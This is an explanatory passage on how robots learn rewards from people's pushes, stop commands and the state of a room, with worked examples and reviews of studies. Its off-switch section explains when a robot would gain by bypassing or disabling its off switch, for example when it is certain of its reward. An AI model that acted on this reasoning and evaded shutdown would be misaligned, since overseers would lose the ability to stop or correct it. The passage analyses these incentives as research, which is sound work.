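This trajectory starts and ends where the plan does, passes through the pushed point, and stays as close to the plan as those constraints allow. The matrix $A$ defines closeness, and the result depends heavily on it.

Suppose a plan has five waypoints and the owner pushes the mug down by 4 cm at the middle one. If distance is the sum of the squared changes at each waypoint, moving any other waypoint only adds to it, so the changes are (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) and the mug dips sharply and comes straight back up. If distance is instead the sum of the squared differences between the changes at neighbouring waypoints, the sharp dip scores 16 + 16 = 32. Spreading the push to the waypoints on either side, with changes of (0, 2, 4, 2, 0), scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 =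 16, which is the lowest possible score if the endpoints stay fixed.

The second answer also comes from a formula. With the ends fixed, three waypoints can move, and for these

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is the column of $A^{-1}$ for the pushed waypoint, scaled so that the waypoint moves by the size of the push. The middle column is (0.5, 1, 0.5), and multiplying it by 4 gives (2, 4, 2).

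The two groundings can teach different rewards. Suppose the owner gains 1 for each centimetre by which each waypoint is lowered, but loses $k$ times the sum of squared differences between neighbours, because uneven motion spills coffee. The robot knows all this except the value of $k$. Suppose also that the owner chooses the best size of push, $p$, without error. If the push spreads, its reward is $2p - kp^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/k$, so a push of 4 cm means that $k = 1/4$. If only the middle waypoint moves, the reward is $p - 2kp^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/(4k)$, and the same push means that $k = 1/16$. The robot then plans the best path for the $k$ it has learned:

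| Distance measured by | Path the push stands for (cm lowered) | Inferred $k$ | Robot's new plan (cm lowered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at each waypoint | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1/16 | 0, 12, 16, 12, 0 |
| Differences between neighbours | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 1/4 | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 |

With the first grounding, the robot infers that the owner will accept a jagged path to get the mug a little lower, and it lowers the mug four times as far as the owner pushed it. The second grounding does well partly because it measures unevenness exactly as the owner's reward does, so it would do less well for an owner with other concerns.

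The calculation also assumes that pushing takes no effort. If effort reduces the owner's reward by a further $e \cdot p^2$, the best push is $1/(k + e)$, and a robot that ignores effort will overestimate $k$. If the owner stopped because the arm was stiff, the robot will infer that they wanted the mug no lower.

Fixing the endpoints limits what the robot can learn from a correction, whatever the matrix. Every option ends where the plan ended, so a push, like a comparison of two paths to the goal, does not show how much the goal is worth. The owner also cannot use a push to ask for a different goal.

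### Testing it on people

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, used deformed paths to learn rewards before Jeon and colleagues made them part of a general framework. Their robot measures the force of a push, spreads it along the planned path, and treats the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person intended. They assume that people tend to choose intended paths with high reward, minus a penalty for effort. To keep up with someone who is holding the arm, they use a Laplace approximation around the robot's own plan. This leaves a simple rule for updating the weights $\theta$ that the reward function gives to its features:

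$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \left( \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R) \right)$$

Here $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the intended path is nearer the table than the planned path, the weight on nearness to the table increases. The robot then plans a new path and continues the task.

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested this on a robot arm with seven joints. In one task the robot tilted a cup that it should have kept upright. In another it carried the cup too high above a table, and in a third it carried the cup over a laptop. The participants saw the desired path beforehand and had to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that gave way and then returned to its plan.

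People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its motion was closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find it more predictable. One participant said it would sometimes "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

This is good evidence that a robot should learn something from being pushed, but weak evidence for the grounding. The comparison robot could not learn at all. The learning robot had only one unknown weight in each task, so almost any interpretation of a push would have moved that weight in the right direction. In the mug example, the sharp dip lowers the waypoints by 4 cm in total, and the spread path lowers them by 8 cm. If the weight on lowering were the only unknown, the update rule would give the same result for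 both paths if $\alpha$ were twice as large for the dip.

Learning a reward from the deformed path can take fewer corrections than simply following that path. In simulations from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot that learned a reward kept a cup away from a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only adopted each deformed path needed more, because each push changed the path locally and the robot learned nothing about laptops from it.

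### Better than the plan, or the best available

Under the choice rule, the person picks approximately the best of all possible pushes. A weaker reading is that the corrected path is better than the one the robot planned. Jeon and colleagues list this as a separate kind of feedback, called improvement. Its choice set contains only those two paths, so an improvement is a comparison in which the person supplies one of the options.

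The difference matters when a push goes too far. Suppose the robot in the rug example has planned the short path, and its owner shoves it too hard, onto the long detour. If the robot assumes that its owner never makes mistakes and could have pushed it onto any of the three paths, it must conclude that the long detour is at least as good as the ordinary detour. That is false under both hypotheses, so the robot has to reject both. If it instead takes the push to mean only that the long detour is at least as good as the planned short path, that is true under R1, where the two tie, and false under R2, so the robot correctly learns that its owner cares about the rug.

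With $\beta = 1$, both readings work. Reading the push as a choice among all three paths raises the belief in R1 to 0.87, and reading it as an improvement raises the belief to 0.97. The improvement reading gives the higher figure because it leaves out the ordinary detour, which an owner who cared about the rug would probably have chosen. It is more robust to clumsiness, but it discards evidence when the person is careful.

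In practice the two readings are hard to keep apart. The update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues starts from a choice among all deformed paths, but the approximation leaves only two of them, the intended path and the plan. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give corrections a choice set containing every possible change to a trajectory, yet the only constraint they draw from a correction is that the new trajectory is at least as good as the old. Their grounding is plain addition:

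$$\psi(\xi, \Delta\xi) = \xi + \Delta\xi$$

Here $\Delta\xi$ specifies the change at every step, so the robot doesn't need a matrix $A$ to fill in missing steps. This suits the data, in which a trained program replays a segment from the same starting point and the correction counts only if it scores higher than the original. A person pushing a robot's arm supplies much less information than a change at every step.

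Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, take a position in between. They train a neural network to score the corrected segment above both the one it replaced and randomly deformed copies of the correction. The copies give the robot more to learn from, but using them this way assumes that the person got the details right. If a push overshoots, some copies will be closer to what the person meant, yet the network learns to score those copies below the correction. In their simulations, six corrections led to lower regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal path) than six demonstrations. They attribute this to the robot updating after each correction, whereas the demonstrations all came before it had learned anything. The simulated people knew their own reward functions and gave feedback to optimise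 them, so this comparison provides little evidence about clumsy teachers.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 real corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. They assume only that the corrected path is better than the rest of the plan, and they apply this assumption in two versions. One compares the average value of the two paths. The other lines the paths up at 30 points and assumes that the corrected path is better at each. To test how well each version could identify where the person wanted the object to go, they measured the divergence between the robot's estimate and a target centred on the true goal, with zero meaning a perfect match. With neural networks, the average divergence was 0.70 for the whole-path version and 0.07 for the point-by-point version.

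A single comparison of whole paths leaves out much of the information in a correction. The point-by-point version, however, rules out corrections that make one stretch worse to improve the whole path. Wang and Fitzgerald also learned from when people intervened, by assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then. Models trained on this assumption predicted the time of the next intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for models trained only on the corrected paths. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. The grounding of Jeon and colleagues uses the time of a push only to decide which waypoint to move.

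### What the person meant to change

A person who pushes a robot arm at one point may have no particular path in mind for the rest of the motion. Losey and colleagues present the intended path as an approximation that helps make learning fast enough, not as a finding about people. Even the choice of norm seems to have been loose. Bajcsy and colleagues say they spread each push along the path using a norm based on acceleration, while the 2021 article, which reports the same ten-person study, describes one based on velocity.

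The most direct test is in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018), whose participants rated after each correction how well the deformed path matched the one they had in mind. In some environments, a norm that links neighbouring waypoints led to better learning than a default assumption did, but different tasks might need different norms. The participants had also seen the optimal path beforehand, so the complete path they had in mind came from the experimenters. Better learning also doesn't show that people intend smooth deformations, because spreading a push across neighbouring waypoints could help simply because most good paths are smooth.

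Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who presses a seven-jointed arm towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and the update rule will then also change the weight on the cup's angle. The choice rule assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward the mistake loses, but errors in a push also depend on where the person is standing and how the arm bends. If these errors are always in the same direction, more pushes will not average them out.

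Losey and colleagues' remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most in each push. They simulated a person who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to accidentally pull it towards their body. This person had to make corrections at an average of 3.6 time steps when the robot updated one weight at a time, and 5.2 when it updated all of them.

In a study with 12 participants, the results were mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one weight at a time led to a more accurate reward function. When only the height was wrong, it helped keep the weight on the angle correct but learned the weight on height less well. In both tasks the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt that they had less to undo, but they did not push for less time or with less force. They also knew which method the robot was using, which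 may have affected their pushes and ratings. Updating one weight at a time also misinterprets pushes that are deliberately meant to change two things at once.

Neither update rule helps if the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for. A robot whose only feature is distance to the goal will treat a push away from a laptop as evidence about the goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that tracking uncertainty does not solve this, because the robot infers which of its hypotheses is right without checking whether any of them is.

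Mehta and Losey compared their network, which does not need a list of features, with two methods that do, using simulated people who gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the list lacked one relevant feature, the network had lower regret than both methods in the tasks of avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. When the list included every feature, the network did worse than both on the cup task. A good list of features therefore makes corrections more informative, but whoever writes it has to foresee what people will want to correct.

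## Stop commands

A push on a robot's arm has a direction and a size. A press of its off switch has neither, so anything the robot learns must come from what the press prevented. Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, "off" and doing nothing. Suppose the robot is following a planned trajectory $\xi_R$ and the press comes at time $t$. The grounding function maps "off" to the path so far, followed by standing still until the end of the run. It maps doing nothing to the path the robot was about to complete:

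$$\psi(\text{off}) = \xi_R^{0:t}\,\xi_R^{t} \cdots \xi_R^{t}, \qquad \psi(\text{nothing}) = \xi_R$$

Both options are now trajectories, and the press becomes a comparison between them.

In the rug example, suppose the robot sets out on the short path and its owner presses the switch after one step. Stopping there gives a reward of −1 under either hypothesis. Finishing the path would have given −3 under R1, where the owner minds about the rug, and +1 under R2. With $\beta = 1$, the owner presses with probability 0.88 under R1 and 0.12 under R2, so the belief in R1 rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A comparison of the short path with the detour gives the same result, because the rewards there also differ by 2, in opposite directions under the two hypotheses.

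### The off-switch game

The two options come from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot has one possible action, worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person. It can take the action at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to press the switch or let it go ahead.

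A perfectly rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when $U$ is positive, so the person's response tells the robot the sign of $U$. Because the robot's aim is to do well by the person, it never loses by waiting:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(U, 0)\right] \geq \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

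Suppose the robot is at the start of the short path, which is worth −3 or +1 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a perfectly rational owner to decide is worth 0.5, because the robot crosses the rug only if the owner doesn't mind. If the owner follows the choice rule with $\beta = 1$, the owner's mistakes reduce the value of waiting to 0.29, which is still better than switching off.

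The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain about the reward and the person is competent. A robot that is certain of R2 expects a reward of 1 from crossing the rug immediately but only 0.73 from waiting, because the owner would press the switch by mistake 27% of the time. The robot therefore does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version in which the person first signals a preference. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

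In the original game, the information in a press matters only because it gives the robot a reason to allow the press. The robot acts once, so it has no further decision to make after being switched off. Jeon and colleagues observe that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward function from "off" feedback. They extended the two options to a run of many steps, where the press can come at any moment, and used the result to update the robot's belief about the reward, which it can use later. They did not extend the theorem about incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the theorem may fail if the robot has other sources of information, because the robot could then disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and decide for itself.

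### Three models of one press

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the choice rule but change the choice set. In their model the person sees the robot's whole planned path and picks the point at which it should stop, and the run ends there. The options are all the beginnings of the path, from not setting out at all to finishing:

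$$P(t \mid \xi_R, r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, r(\xi_R^{0:t})\right)}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} \exp\left(\beta \, r(\xi_R^{0:k})\right)}$$

If the second and third steps of the short path are on the rug, stopping after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps gives a reward of 0, −1, −4, −7 or −3 under R1, and 0, −1, −2, −3 or +1 under R2. The owner stops the robot after one step with probability 0.256 under R1 and 0.086 under R2, so the belief in R1 rises to 0.75. This is lower than 0.88 because an owner who minded the robot crossing the rug would most likely have stopped it before it set out.

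Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give up the choice between options. They use a hazard rate, which is the probability that a stop happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The rate grows with the robot's accumulated mistakes:

$$D_\tau = \Delta_\tau + \rho \, D_{\tau - 1}, \qquad h(\tau) = 1 - e^{-\lambda D_\tau}$$

Here $\Delta_\tau = V^*(s_\tau) - Q^*(s_\tau, a_\tau)$ is the shortfall of the robot's latest action, the same quantity that segment regret adds up, and $D_\tau$ is the running total, which starts at zero. A larger $\lambda$ describes a less forgiving supervisor, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how slowly old mistakes fade. The probability of a stop at time $\tau$ is the hazard at that time multiplied by the probability of no earlier stop:

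$$P(\text{stop at } \tau \mid r) = h(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau - 1} \left(1 - h(t)\right)$$

To apply this to the rug, suppose that the short path and the detour share their first step, and that the robot can only move along one of the three paths. Under R1, the robot makes its one mistake at the second step, when it walks onto the rug instead of around it, and the shortfall is 2. Under R2 it makes no mistake at all. The models then give these beliefs in R1:

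| When the owner stops the robot | Off or nothing (Jeon and colleagues) | Choice of stopping time (Ghosal and colleagues) | Hazard rate (Baur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step, before the rug | 0.88 | 0.75 | undefined |
| After 2 steps, on the rug | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1 |
| After 3 steps, rug crossed | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |

The two-option model evaluates a press using only the steps that remain. After three steps, only the final step to the goal is left, and it is worth the same under both hypotheses. A press at that point is therefore an equally bad mistake under either, and the robot learns nothing from it. The hazard model bases the probability of a press on what the robot has already done. Before the rug, the robot has done nothing wrong under either hypothesis, so a press has probability zero under both, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

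Once the robot is on the rug, the hazard model makes a press possible under R1 and impossible under R2, so a single press makes the robot certain of R1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the owner leaned on the button by accident, no later evidence could restore R2. Infinite $\beta$ causes the same problem in the choice rule. A small constant chance of an accidental press would fix both the missing answer and the false certainty, but the formula has no such term. In Baur and colleagues' method, a neural network estimates the Q-values, so the estimated shortfalls will rarely be exactly zero, which probably reduces the problem in practice.

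Choosing a stopping time gives the strangest result of the three. If the owner presses stop as soon as the robot steps on the rug, the robot's belief that they mind about the rug falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The model assumes that the owner knew the path in advance and could have stopped the robot anywhere on it. An owner who minded would have stopped it before the rug, and stopping on the rug also gives up the reward for reaching the goal. This assumption suits a person editing a plan on a screen, but if a person tries to protect the rug and reacts half a second late, the robot treats the stop as evidence that they don't mind about it.

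### When the person does not know the plan

Both choice models require the person to know what the robot plans to do. In the off-switch game the robot announces its action, and Ghosal and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Jeon and colleagues build it into the grounding, which equates doing nothing with the robot's actual plan.

Suppose the owner does not mind about the rug but wrongly thinks the robot is setting off on the long detour, which is worth −3. Stopping after one step is worth −1, so the owner presses with probability 0.88. An owner who does mind would do the same, because the long detour avoids the rug. The press is therefore no evidence of whether the owner minds. But the robot knows it was on the short path, so it compares −1 with the short path's rewards and raises its belief in R1 to 0.88.

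The framework can accommodate this if "nothing" maps to the path the person expected. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do something similar for takeovers, where a person seizes the controls instead of stopping the robot. The person in their model has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on a mental model $\hat{\pi}$ of what the robot will do. If the person's own choice would be action $a$, the probability of a takeover is

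$$P(\text{take over} \mid s, a) = F\left(Q(s, a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\left[Q(s, a')\right] - c\right)$$

where $F$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution and $c$ is the effort of intervening. One neural network learns the mental model while another learns how to do the task. In four simulated tasks, with 15 runs of data each, the method did at least as well as five alternatives. The simulated people took over according to this same formula, however, so those results show the benefit of knowing how people intervene, and cannot show that people intervene this way.

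Data from real people suggest a different trigger, a lack of recent progress. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded 8 people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. They judged the robot's actions using value estimates from a separate program trained to do each task well. Relative to the best action, the robot's action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases much better, with people taking over when the robot had stalled or was losing ground.

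A simulated supervisor built on that finding ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people's interventions did. Simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random matched that order less closely. The match is limited evidence, because Teegavarapu and colleagues tuned the simulation on real intervention data and compared only six methods. The interventions were also takeovers, and a person who can only switch a robot off may need a stronger reason than a stall to do so.

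Still, the finding is a problem for all three models. An owner who doesn't care about the rug might switch the robot off because it has been dithering at the rug's edge, and the two-option model would count this as evidence for R1. The hazard model is closer to the data because it responds to a history rather than a single moment. But Baur and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1 in their simulations, so a mistake made two steps ago counts one hundredth as much as a mistake made now. The supervisor therefore reacts mostly to the latest action, which Teegavarapu and colleagues did not find.

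### When stopping does harm

In the off-switch game, "off" is worth 0 by definition. With only one action, this is a harmless choice of scale, but over a longer run the value of stopping depends on where the robot stops. A car that halts on a motorway is in more danger than one that keeps driving, and a drone that loses power in flight falls.

The two choice models treat the time after a stop differently. Jeon and colleagues include the time spent standing still in the trajectory, so its reward can reflect the harm of blocking a road, provided the robot correctly predicts what will happen after the press. Ghosal and colleagues end the run at the stop, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. The difference doesn't show in the rug example because standing still carries no penalty there.

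Suppose instead that a stopped robot blocks a doorway, which reduces the owner's reward by 3. Stopping after one step is now worth −4 under both hypotheses, while carrying on is worth −3 if the owner minds about the rug and +1 if not. The owner now presses stop only 27% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

| What the owner does after 1 step | Belief in R1 if stopping is free | Belief in R1 if stopping costs 3 |
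|---|---|---|
| Presses | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Does nothing | 0.12 | 0.42 |

When stopping the robot does harm, a press is stronger evidence of disapproval, and doing nothing is much weaker evidence of approval. A robot that overlooks this harm will learn a little too slowly from a press. Its more serious error will be that it is much too ready to treat inaction as approval. If the owner lets it cross the rug because stopping it would block a doorway, which is worse, it will cross the rug with growing confidence. The effort of pressing has the same effect as harm from stopping, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula includes the term $c$ to account for that effort.

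### Moments without a press

If pressing the stop button is a choice, so is not pressing it at each moment when the person could. The off-switch game already works this way, since a robot that is allowed to go ahead learns that its action is probably good. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) used both interventions and their absence to constrain the values that a robot car assigns to its actions. The method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

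The formula that Jeon and colleagues give for "off" covers only the press, not the earlier moments when the owner could have pressed but didn't. Including those moments can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the owner could also have pressed before the robot set out, when stopping was worth 0 and the short path was worth −3 to an owner who minded it and +1 to one who did not. The probability of not pressing then was 0.05 for an owner who minded and 0.73 for one who did not. If the robot multiplies these by the probabilities of the press after one step, its belief in R1 is 0.32 instead of 0.88.

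That calculation is correct if the owner knew the plan at the start and was ready to press the button, but badly wrong if the owner realised where the robot was heading only after the first step. The result also depends on how the robot divides up time. If the robot counts two chances to press before the first step instead of one, the belief drops to 0.03, although the owner has done nothing differently. The robot is counting one decision several times, an error that resembles the one caused by near-copies in a choice set.

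A single choice of stopping time avoids the double counting because the option "stop after one step" already includes not having stopped before. A completed crossing is the last option on the list, and it lowers the belief in R1 to 0.05. The hazard model also accounts for silence. When a run ends without a stop, Baur and colleagues treat the stopping time as censored, the survival-analysis term for an event that had not happened when observation ended. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a completed crossing has probability 0.11 under R1 and 1 under R2, and the belief in R1 falls to 0.10.

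This assumes that silence means the person watched and was content. If there is an even chance that the owner was looking elsewhere, their failure to press stop after the first step lowers the belief in R1 only to 0.37, not to 0.12. A patient owner's silence can also mislead the robot. If the owner's true $\lambda$ is 0.05 instead of 1, an owner who minds about the rug will let the robot complete the crossing 89% of the time, and the robot will still conclude that the owner probably does not mind.

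Baur and colleagues tested an error of that size in two small grid worlds. They scored the learned behaviour on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a nearly optimal one gets 100. A robot that learned from stops alone scored 84 and 90 when it had the right model of the supervisor, but only 29 and 20 when the simulated supervisor was one-twentieth as sensitive as the robot assumed. The averages come from ten runs and are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 and 13, but the drop is far larger. Other kinds of feedback can make up for most of this loss.

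### How much a stop can teach

Even with a correct model of the person, each stop narrows down the reward function only a little. Larian and colleagues use the two-option model and assume the person makes no mistakes, so each stop becomes one inequality on the reward function. In a small grid world, five stops ruled out fewer candidate reward functions than five demonstrations, five corrections or five comparisons. Stops also ruled out the fewest when the researchers allowed unlimited feedback of each kind.

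One proven reason that stops can reveal less than comparisons between paths is that a stop compares a path only with its own beginning. The inequality can therefore involve only features that occur along that path. If only the long detour has a puddle, stopping the robot on the short path will never show whether the owner minds it getting wet, but comparing the two paths could.

A stop command also does not show what the robot should have done instead. A reward function that penalises every step and gives nothing for reaching the goal is consistent with any number of stop commands, and a robot that adopted it would stand still. The robot has to learn that anything is worth doing from the moments when the person let it continue, or from other feedback. Ignoring silence therefore discards useful evidence, even though silence is hard to interpret.

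Baur and colleagues compared stops with demonstrations in a grid world with a cliff. Observing 256 runs, some with a stop and some without, led to a score of 84, while observing only 64 led to a score of 17. A single demonstration led to a score of 80.

Stops have the advantage of coming at informative moments. Larian and colleagues also used a grid world with lava, where touching the lava was by far the worst outcome. When they drew feedback at random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons, where regret is the reward lost in new layouts relative to the best possible behaviour. Most of the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched. These stops were simulated, as were those of Ghosal and colleagues and Baur and colleagues. The advantage therefore depends on people pressing the button shortly before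 the harm, as the two-option model assumes, rather than after it.

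## The state of the world as evidence of what people want

People leave evidence of what they want even before there is a robot for them to push or stop. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning a reward function from a single observation, the state of the environment when the robot starts work. People have already been acting in that environment to suit themselves, so its state reflects their preferences.

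A written reward can leave out things that people care about. Suppose Alice asks her robot to go to a door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. People often forget such preferences because the room already satisfies them. But if Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, she has probably been taking care, since many other ways of moving around would have broken it. Earlier methods protected the vase by penalising changes in general, or changes that the robot could not undo, but these penalties also discourage changes that Alice wants.

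### Adding up the possible pasts

The robot did not see what Alice did, so it considers everything she could have done. Let $s_0$ be the state that the robot finds, and suppose Alice had been acting for $T$ steps. The probability of finding $s_0$ is the total probability of all the pasts that end there:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \,:\, \xi \text{ ends in } s_0} P(\xi \mid r)$$

Each term is the probability of a demonstration, which the choice rule already gives. Shah and colleagues apply the rule one step at a time, which makes no difference when the outcomes of actions aren't random.

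In the rug example, suppose that walking on the rug leaves permanent footprints and that the owner has crossed the room once since buying it. The robot finds no footprints, so the owner must have taken the detour or the long detour. The probabilities of these two routes add up to 0.893 under R1, where the owner cares about the rug, and 0.133 under R2. The robot's belief in R1 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.87. Watching the owner take the detour would have given the same figure, because the two detours have equal rewards under each hypothesis.

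A realistic room has far too many possible pasts to list. Shah and colleagues propose an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. It starts with a guess at the weights and works out how Alice would behave if the guess were right. It then weights each past by how probable it is given the observed state, adjusts the guess to make the probable pasts more probable, and repeats. The algorithm calculates one time step at a time and reuses calculations for pasts that pass through the same state. It produces a single best estimate of the weights. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the full range of plausible weights, but this was slower and noisier.

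A robot that acted on this estimate alone would usually do nothing, because $s_0$ is likely to have the highest reward of any state. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred weights to those of the written reward, with a number $\lambda$ that sets the balance:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{written}}$$

### Vases, trains and apples

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of which had an easy and a hard version. In each, the written reward could leave out something Alice wanted. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed the written reward alone, one with a penalty for any change in the features, and one with a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. They tuned the balance between the written reward and the other term for every method.

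| World | Written reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needing batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
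| Train needing batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from changing position. RLSP used a model in which the train moved by itself, so it did not attribute the train's position to Alice. In the apple world, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The basket had started empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and the robot continued picking them.

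The battery world shows how ambiguous a single state can be. One of two batteries was missing and the train was running, so RLSP correctly inferred that Alice wanted a working train. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because someone trying to get rid of them would have left almost the same state. The second inference did no harm because the robot's only use for a battery was to put it in the train. If the world had also contained a bin, the robot might have thrown the remaining battery away.

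RLSP broke the distant vase because no reasonable route from Alice's starting point to her goal went near it, so the vase's survival was no evidence that she cared about it. That inference is correct, but a robot with no evidence about vases should not conclude that it may break them. The penalties for change and lost reachability provide the caution that RLSP lacks here.

Shah and colleagues designed all five worlds to demonstrate the method's properties. The worlds show that a state can contain information about preferences and that an algorithm can extract it. No real people had lived in them, so they do not test how well people's surroundings reveal what they want.

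### What the robot has to know already

In those tests, the robot knew where Alice had started, how long she had been acting, how the environment worked, and which features might matter. A person watching a demonstration can see most of this, but a robot that finds only a rug has to assume it.

The starting state caused the least trouble. When Shah and colleagues gave the robot a uniform distribution over all possible starting states, it generally learned weaker preferences but still behaved well. It even avoided the distant vase, because an Alice who had started elsewhere might have had to walk around it. In the rug example, suppose there is an even chance that the rug already had footprints when the owner moved in. A pristine rug still raises the belief in R1 to 0.87, because footprints are permanent and the rug cannot have started with any. But a marked rug raises the belief in R2 only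 to 0.63, down from 0.89.

The length of the past matters more. If the owner has crossed the room twice, choosing a path afresh each time, a pristine rug raises the robot's belief in R1 to 0.98. Five crossings raise it above 0.999, so a robot that assumes five when the owner has crossed only once will be much too confident. If the rug is marked, assuming too many crossings makes the robot less confident in R2 than it should be. Footprints raise its belief in R2 to 0.89 after one crossing but only to 0.53 after 20, because an owner who minds about the rug would probably have slipped up at least once in that time.

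Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave RLSP the wrong value of $T$. If $T$ was too small, the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted. If it was too large, the robot still learned what not to do, since a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it, but it became worse at inferring her task. If Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, for example, the robot would infer that she didn't want apples very much. In the battery world, a train could still be running after 100 steps only if Alice had waited until the 98th to insert the battery, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

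They conclude that performance "degrades gracefully", because the robot never did worse than it did with the written reward alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to $T$. Both can be right, because the written reward limits how badly the robot behaves but does not make the inference about Alice more accurate.

Chandra and colleagues consider pasts of every length instead of one fixed length. They also assume that the snapshot was equally likely to come at any point on a person's path, rather than that Alice had just finished when the robot arrived. Under the old assumption, a robot that arrives while its owner has the rug rolled up to mop the floor would infer that the owner likes it rolled up. Their method also needs far less computation because it traces paths backwards from the observed state, as graphics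 software traces light backwards from a camera. In a 7-by-7 grid, an earlier method needed more than 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal, while theirs reached comparable quality with 10.

They wanted to model how people interpret a scene. They showed 200 participants snapshots such as a stack of letter blocks that someone had left half-finished because of a fire alarm, and asked which word the person had been spelling or which blocks they had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with the participants'. This is evidence that people interpret scenes roughly as the sum over pasts does, but it doesn't show that these interpretations are accurate in real homes. The model also gives each person a single goal, so it can infer where someone was heading but not that they would rather avoid a rug.

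The other two assumptions, known dynamics and hand-written features, limited RLSP to grid worlds. A robot that doesn't know that footprints disappear by themselves four times in five will raise its belief in R1 to 0.87 when it sees a pristine rug, when the correct figure is 0.54. Deep RLSP, a 2021 extension, learns both the dynamics and the features, which removes much of the hand-coding. One neural network learns features, and others learn to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, the method reproduced particular skills from a single state, but each state came from a program that already performed the skill optimally. The experiment shows that simulating the past can work in more complex environments, but leaves open whether it can recover preferences from what people leave behind in everyday life.

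### Turning the state into a choice

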